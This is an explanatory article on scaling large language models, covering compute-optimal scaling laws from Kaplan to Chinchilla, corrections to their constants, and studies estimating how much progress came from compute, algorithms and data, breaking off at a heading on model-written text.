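# Scaling as the main route to capability in large language models, and what its data and data centres cost

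## What does it mean to scale a language model, and why did developers bet on it?

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Scaling such a model means giving it more adjustable parts, more text to learn from and more computation to learn with, usually all at once. Developers have done this since about 2018, at fast-growing expense, and the models have improved greatly. Over the same years, researchers also found better algorithms, prepared better data and added new stages of training, so the improvement alone doesn't show how much scaling contributed.

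### How a model learns, and what the learning costs

In pretraining, the first stage, a model goes through a very large body of text and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. A large model has billions of them. The model combines the incoming tokens with its parameters by multiplication and addition to produce a probability for every token that could come next. Training then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. Grammar and chemistry both help with prediction, so the parameters come to encode some of each, even though nobody programs them in.

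Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's guesses are scored. The model is given the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 50% scores 0.69, one of 25% scores 1.39, and one of 100% scores 0. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is its average score over text it has not seen, and lower is better. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

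The cost of training has a rough formula too. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations as follows. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so N parameters cost 2N FLOP per token. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, another 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text

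C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute. The estimate leaves out some operations, such as those that compare tokens with one another. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked it against a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

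### Dividing the budget between parameters and data

Under this formula, doubling the parameters adds as much to the cost of training as doubling the text. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide which to favour, and at the largest sizes there is usually money for only one attempt.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data or compute grew. The curves were power laws, so each doubling of the parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The depth and width of the network hardly mattered by comparison. They advised developers to spend most of any new money on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal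 Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), this advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. By 2022 the largest conventional model had 530 billion parameters but had been trained on only 270 billion tokens.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann and colleagues came to a different answer. They trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

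L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having seen only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

With C fixed, any increase in N forces an equal proportional cut in D, so the best split is where one percent more parameters would reduce the loss as much as one percent more tokens. That happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which makes the best N grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to a half, so parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate and keep a nearly constant ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) treats this step as the key insight of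 the approach. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the exponent at 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and their work led to the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For a model with those numbers, the formula gives a penalty of 0.05 for limited parameters and 0.25 for limited data, so Gopher had been trained on far too little text. To test the formula, DeepMind used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test and was much cheaper to run.

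The 2020 advice was far off mostly because it came from experiments on small models. Porian and colleagues reproduced it and then traced the causes of the error in more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets the power started at 0.84. Counting the computation in the network's last layer, which the 2020 paper had left out and which matters most in small models, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase of small adjustments that had lasted too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50. The schedule on which adjustments shrink during training, which was DeepMind's own explanation, mattered little. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating training runs from the DeepMind formula. When the simulations included only small models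 and left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, they gave a power close to the 2020 paper's 0.73.

The DeepMind constants were also flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. This was because β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28 and because the fitting program had stopped too early, the latter of which the original team confirmed. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts Chinchilla's own design, while the corrected ones (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) imply about 20. A finer reading of the chart in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) again puts the power at about 0.50, but with a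 margin of error more than forty times wider than the one DeepMind reported. The advice to grow parameters and data together has therefore held up.

Developers don't always follow the advice to train on 20 tokens per parameter, often for good reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may train a smaller one on far more text, because a smaller model costs less each time it answers.

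### What more compute buys

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants as first published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), the penalty for limited parameters is 0.083 and the penalty for limited data is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If compute increases tenfold and the increase is split evenly, N and D each grow by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.16.

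| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.07 and the next by about 0.05, because each removes some 29% of the loss remaining above E (about a third, with the corrected constants). On this curve the loss never stops falling, but each tenfold increase lowers it by less than the last and needs three times as much text, which may not exist.

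The bottom row deserves some caution because DeepMind fitted the formula to models of at most 16 billion parameters and already saw signs of a bend at the upper end. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and finds that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating any such law as a local, empirical model.

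A hundredfold increase in spending lowers the loss only from 1.94 to 1.81, but that drop can matter more than its size suggests. No model can get the loss below 1.69, and measured from that floor, the increase halves the remaining error. In a thought experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, adding random tokens to the text raises the loss by a constant though the model is as good as before, so the distance from the floor is the better measure. The loss is an average per token, so small differences multiply over a passage. A model whose loss is 0.12 lower gives 100 tokens of real text about 200,000 times the probability. The average also counts every token equally. Most tokens are easy to predict, but a proof or a program can fail on a single wrong symbol, so a slight improvement on the few hard tokens may decide whether the whole answer works.

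Chinchilla and Gopher give an idea of how differences in loss relate to differences in test scores. Chinchilla's loss on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was only about 0.08 lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and on BIG-bench, a mixed collection of reasoning and language tasks, it scored 65.1% against 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that the difference in loss might overstate Chinchilla's advantage, because its larger training set was more likely to contain the test articles, and they put more weight on the MMLU and BIG-bench results.

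Still, nobody can predict a model's abilities from its loss. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him and adds that the loss covers only pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Ability can also rise while the loss hardly changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss on its own code fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026.

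### The case for the bet

The best-known argument for scaling, Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, is older than the formulas. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looks back over 70 years of AI and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then stalled, and the breakthrough came from people who ran search or learning on far more computation. The lesson is bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost. Sutton wants AI agents that "can discover like we can", rather than agents that only contain what people have already discovered.

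This argument from history rests on computation getting exponentially cheaper, so that the machine a general method needs eventually becomes affordable. Instead of waiting, the developers of language models bought far more computation than falling prices alone would have given them. That is a bolder bet than anything in the essay, and it needed a better reason than precedent.

The scaling laws gave developers a reason to bet on larger models. A developer could train a handful of small models, draw the curve and estimate the loss of a run that cost a thousand times more before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to keep performing better, and GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of the largest model in their experiments, was an early test. Shown five sample questions per subject, it scored 43.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% and the average human rater got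 34.5%. Gopher and then Chinchilla followed within two years. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, already above the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had expected for June 2023. To people deciding on the next budget, scaling seemed to be working as predicted.

Some industry leaders still defend this view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a predictor on a very large body of data.

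"Brute force" is a pejorative name for scaling. In Sutton's account, it came from chess researchers whose programs encoded human understanding of the game. After a machine relying on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, they said that brute force had won this time but was not a general strategy, and that people don't play chess that way. Nielsen, a self-described outsider, uses "brute force computation" more neutrally in notes on Sutton's essay, to cover both search and learning. Applied to language models, the complaint would be that size substitutes for understanding and that the method will stop working or become unaffordable. Shrinking returns make the worry about the method's future a serious one. But "brute force" is an incomplete description of what developers did, because Chinchilla beat Gopher without a larger compute budget.

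### Getting more from the same compute

Gains of that kind are software progress. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines it as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. The size of a single improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, which is the old compute requirement divided by the new one. If a certain test score used to take 10²⁴ FLOP and a new method reaches it with 2.5 × 10²³, the gain is 4. A developer who keeps using 10²⁴ FLOP then gets the result that would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ with the old method.

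Gopher's predicted loss, using the published constants, is 1.99. A model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens has the same predicted loss but needs only 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³. This compute-equivalent gain of about 3.4, or about 2 with the corrected constants, comes entirely from switching from Gopher's ratio of parameters to training tokens to Chinchilla's. Later gains were larger. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU.

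## How much of the improvement up to 2025 came from more compute?

The cleanest way to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods would be to train an old design on a modern budget, but hardly anyone spends that much on one. Researchers have mostly used records of existing models instead. They collect each model's size, amount of training text, release date and performance, then fit a formula to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods.

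### The record from 2012 to 2023

For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected loss measurements for more than 400 models on standard sets of Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. About 230 of the models had complete enough records to use. The earliest, from 2012, were recurrent networks, an older design that struggled to form coherent sentences.

The team started from DeepMind's formula for the loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and let each parameter and each token become more effective as the years passed:

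N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. Better methods make a later model behave like an older one with more parameters (N) and more text (D). The rates a and b measure how fast the effective N and D grow, respectively. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

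Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of this statistical model by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the versions gave a halving time of 7.5 months, with a range from under 2 to over 22. At their headline figure of about eight months, the same result takes roughly a third of the compute a year later.

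At that pace, better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Over the same period, developers increased actual compute about a million-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where actual compute supplied roughly 60% of the total. But the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the data shows an efficiency gain that large, and some methods that help a very large model do little for a small one.

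The team also divided the credit with a Shapley decomposition, a game theory technique for sharing out a joint result. Suppose an old model scores 40 on some test. With more compute it would score 60, with better methods 50, and with both 80. If compute comes first, it adds 20 points and the methods add the other 20. If the methods come first, they add 10 and compute adds 30. The decomposition averages each one's contribution over every possible order, which here gives compute 25 of the 40 points and the methods 15.

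Ho and colleagues compared pairs of models from different years and attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more text, and 5–40% to better methods. Better methods accounted for 24% of the improvement between a recurrent network of 2012 and GPT-3, but only 7% between an early transformer of 2018 (the design behind today's language models) and GPT-3. The researchers favour the explanation that spending on compute began growing faster around 2018, while methods kept improving at much the same pace. Scale mattered less in image classification, where Epoch AI had earlier attributed about 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

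### An objection about who used the most compute

In this formula, the quality of a developer's methods depends only on the date, as if everyone who trained a model in 2022 had equally good methods. Methods differed between developers, and Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that ignoring this can distort the result in either direction.

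The fit underestimates progress in methods if the developers with the most text also had the best methods. Their models did well for both reasons, but the records contain only the amount of text, so the fit attributes the whole advantage to text. The error can also go the other way, because a developer with better methods may be able to lead the market without a huge dataset. If the largest datasets therefore belong to developers with weaker methods, text looks less useful than it is and the fit overestimates progress in methods. In Whitfill's simulations, where methods truly improved at 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between text and methods lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

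There is some evidence for the second case. Experiments that held the methods fixed gave a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent for text, while Ho and colleagues' data gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Taken literally, correcting for this would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years, an improvement of only 12% a year. Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first estimate, since the two values of β could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

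Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also reported that updated data had widened the 95% interval for the yearly gain to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. He still thinks that methods improve several-fold a year, partly because different ways of estimating the gain give similar results. The gap in MMLU scores between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, for instance, implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. At 12% a year, five years of progress would amount to less than a doubling, which seems far too little to explain the gap between those two models. So the full ninefold correction is probably too large. Any correction in that direction would raise the share of the improvement attributed to compute, because it would mean that methods had improved more slowly.

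Developers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this in its forecasts by assuming that investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress. If this assumption is right, even an exact split of the improvement between compute and methods would understate what the spending on compute achieved.

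### 809 models from 2022 to 2025

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers a shorter and more recent period and allows each major developer its own level of efficiency. This accounts for lasting differences between developers, which are one part of Whitfill's objection, but a developer may still choose a model's size to suit the methods it has at the time.

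Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They calculated training compute as 6ND and fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β · log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about −1 for 27%. Log-odds are a suitable scale because a score can't go above 100%, so equal improvements in a model add fewer points as its score nears that limit. The period term captures progress that all developers shared, the developer term captures what one company does better than others (the "secret sauce" of the title), and the residual captures what is specific to a single model.

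Tenfold more compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, scored 0.69 higher than models from the first, October 2022 to September 2023, with the same compute and developer. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 and converting from the log scale makes this gain equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain shared across developers was roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimate from Ho and colleagues. Models from the middle period had already gained 0.70 over the first, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude that shared progress stopped in early 2024.

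Some developers got much more out of each unit of compute than others. Compared with a group of small developers, Microsoft and Nvidia got about 60 times as much, Google about 6 times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The coefficients for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI imply factors of about 10, 9 and 13, but their standard errors are nearly as large as the coefficients, so the data don't show that these three had any advantage.

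The large efficiency factors also need careful interpretation, because some of the apparent gain comes from compute used by another model. Epoch AI mentions Microsoft's Phi series as a good example of what synthetic text can do, but the usual way of counting compute leaves out what the larger model used to write such text.

Models from the same company also differed in how efficiently they used compute. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, it was 186 times as efficient, perhaps because some developers trained particular models for mathematics.

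### Why compute explains 32% in one place and 88% in another

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores, according to a Shapley decomposition. That figure is about why one model, picked at random, scores higher than another. In explaining how the best models got so good, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

Most of the 809 models are small, and many are closely related. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models derive from 211 base models, and where a derived model had no token count, Mertens and colleagues used its base model's. Related models can have the same recorded compute but quite different scores, and compute cannot explain those differences. Peculiarities of individual models account for 47% of the variation. Among the major developers alone, compute's share rises to 45%. Release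 date explains very little, partly because all the models came out within two and a half years of each other.

At the frontier, differences in compute far outweigh everything else. In this dataset, the best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best of the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. GPT-4.5's recorded compute was almost 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B, a much larger factor than the shared gain of 7.5.

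Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These are shares of each model's whole performance, so they depend on how small a model is used as the baseline. The rise between the two models is a better guide. Performance rose by 2.5 in log-odds, to which compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the developer +0.3 and the individual models −1.3. Compute alone therefore accounts for more than the entire rise, and GPT-4.5 did rather badly for its size by OpenAI's standards.

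For less capable models, by contrast, the improvement came entirely from better methods. The smallest amount of compute that a major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. This matters for developers who can't afford the largest training runs. However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, and the compute figure covers only the retraining.

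### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has never published. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷. They acknowledge that such figures are uncertain and take them from the *Models Table*, a public list kept by the analyst Alan D. Thompson, which gives GPT-4.5 4.5 trillion parameters. A model of that size would have to train on about 150 trillion tokens of text to use 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the largest total in Thompson's comparison of recent open-weight models is 33 trillion.

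Other estimates are much lower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, the run used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The blogger lennxa, in *GPT-4.5*, repeats an estimate of about ten times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A separate Epoch AI list gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that figure is derived from the model's benchmark scores, so it is little use for testing how compute affects them.

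Much of the gap probably comes from how the parameters were counted. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula 6ND should include only these active parameters, but the table lists all of them. Thompson (2026) notes that the total can be ten times the active number. lennxa reproduces an estimate that GPT-4.5 has 5 to 7 trillion parameters, of which about 600 billion are active. Dividing 4 × 10²⁷ by ten gives 4 × 10²⁶, which is within the range estimated from the chips.

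The table below recalculates how much of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 came from compute. The third column uses the paper's main slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute. The last column uses 0.47, the slope that Mertens and colleagues found among the 61 larger models from major developers.

| Compute of GPT-4.5 | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Share of the rise, slope 0.79 | Share of the rise, slope 0.47 |
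|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (Mertens and colleagues) | 5,000-fold | 115% | 68% |
| 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP (chips, high) | 720-fold | 89% | 53% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (chips, low) | 160-fold | 68% | 40% |

The estimate in the lower right corner is probably too pessimistic. If the dataset overstates the compute of the largest models, that error also flattens the slope among them, so correcting the compute figures would partly correct the slope. Compute probably still accounts for more than half of the rise between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, but no longer for all of it.

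Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the estimates from the *Models Table*, and compute remained the largest factor. This check has the same flaw, because they enter too high a figure, 10^25.8 FLOP, for DeepSeek-V3, the best remaining model. That figure fits the model's total of 685 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts and uses only about 37 billion for each token, which gives roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI also leaves it off its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute explains about four-fifths of DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama 2 70B with the entered figure, but about a quarter with the lower one.

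The compute figures also mostly cover pretraining, because few developers publish how many tokens they used afterwards. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. With those models included, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on scale, although scale remained the largest factor.

### Starting from GPT-4 instead

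Llama 2 70B was the best model of the first period only within this dataset. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B. A good part of the 5,000-fold growth therefore comes from measuring from an open-weight model that was already well behind the frontier in compute.

Estimates from the chips put the growth in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 at between 6-fold and 27-fold. At 0.79 per tenfold increase, that adds 0.6 to 1.1 to the log-odds. Shared progress in methods added 0.7 over about the same time. The paper's coefficients therefore imply that compute and shared methods contributed comparable amounts at the real frontier, with compute perhaps somewhat ahead. This calculation is rough, but it is consistent with the long record. Compute could dominate from 2012 to 2023 because developers increased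 it a million-fold, and once its growth slowed, more of the improvement had to come from other sources.

Growth in training compute slowed among the models considered best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, used less than twice as much as GPT-4. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 was the one very large exception, and it disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still did better on many practical tasks, including coding, mainly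 because OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training.

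## Where did the gains in efficiency come from?

Ho and colleagues inferred their 22,000-fold gain from a curve fitted to dates and losses, without adding up the gains from individual methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to add them up by retraining small models with and without the best-known improvements of 2012 to 2023. Most of the improvements saved very little compute.

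### Taking a transformer apart

The team started from a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They ran ablations, replacing one component at a time with its older counterpart and retraining the model. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

The largest gain in efficiency, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the network's internal numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it. AdamW, a training procedure that sets the size of the adjustment separately for each parameter, improved efficiency 1.67-fold over a simpler procedure. Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark the order of tokens, improved it 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function, the simple curve each layer applies to its numbers, improved it 1.17-fold. The schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training had little effect.

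The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer", close to the original 2017 design, by reverting four components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured 1.33 times. They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. Multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain here, but they measured 7.9-fold. They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than it did in a Model T, so swapping parts one at a time makes each part look more important than it was.

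Some improvements are hard to test in such a small model, so the team took estimates from other research: 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76-fold, a factor of 290 short of 22,000.

### How the transformer's advantage grows

The small size of the test models could explain much of the shortfall. An improvement that halves the compute a small model needs may also halve it for a large one, but some improvements save a larger proportion as the compute budget grows, and experiments on small models will understate those gains.

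To look for such gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could remove on this text. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. Setting the two curves equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, nearly the same as the modern transformer's, which suggests that the smaller changes since 2017 give roughly constant gains as compute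 grows.

Switching from the 2020 advice on model size to Chinchilla's also matters more at larger budgets, because the older advice gives a growing share of the budget to parameters and so its error widens. Using DeepMind's loss formula, the team calculated that switching improves compute efficiency about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7-fold at 10²³ FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute used to train a notable model in 2023. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale.

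| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the 2020 advice | 352-fold | 72% |
| Switch to Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to tokens | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total gain is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold for Ho and colleagues, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The gap could be due to better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or an error in the exponents.

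### Five orders of magnitude

The estimated gain relies on extrapolating from small models. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team had to extend the curve by five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 levels of compute. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer scaling exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still pass through the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The total also depends on how far the curves are extended. An earlier version of the paper extended them to 10²³ FLOP and got a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

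The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size, since the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range of the experiments. The 88% might be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain from mixtures of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain also rises with compute. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

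### The case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues instead that much of the progress came from better training data, and that "algorithmic progress" has become a name for whatever compute doesn't explain. His main example compares Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2. The two have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training dataset, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and he expects it would still outperform Qwen3 if both were tested on obscure forum posts from 2008.

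Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence, and he proposed settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public dataset, from OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to) to UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered selection from the whole web). They trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while six years of better recipes matched a 3.7-fold increase.

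Those two factors multiply to 44, but when Patel and Han measured the change from the oldest pair to the newest, the joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As with the ablations, the separate gains together exceed the joint gain. Crediting data first and recipes with the remainder would attribute nearly all of the joint gain to data.

The choice of benchmarks also influenced the result. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes research papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile might do better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

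It is also unclear how far gains from filtering carry over to large models. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They trained models on the whole sample and on what was left after each of five filters, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they were trained on it enough times. These larger models even benefited from added documents with the words in random order, presumably because such documents still show which words occur together.

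Filtering raises the quality of training data but leaves less of it, so a large model with enough compute runs out of good text while it still has capacity to learn more. Unfiltered data then becomes the better choice, but that point is a long way off in practice. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that it comes at around 10³⁰ FLOP, well over a thousand times the upper estimate for GPT-4.5. Their result suggests that the gain from filtering shrinks with scale, whereas the transformer's advantage grows.

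### Text written by other models

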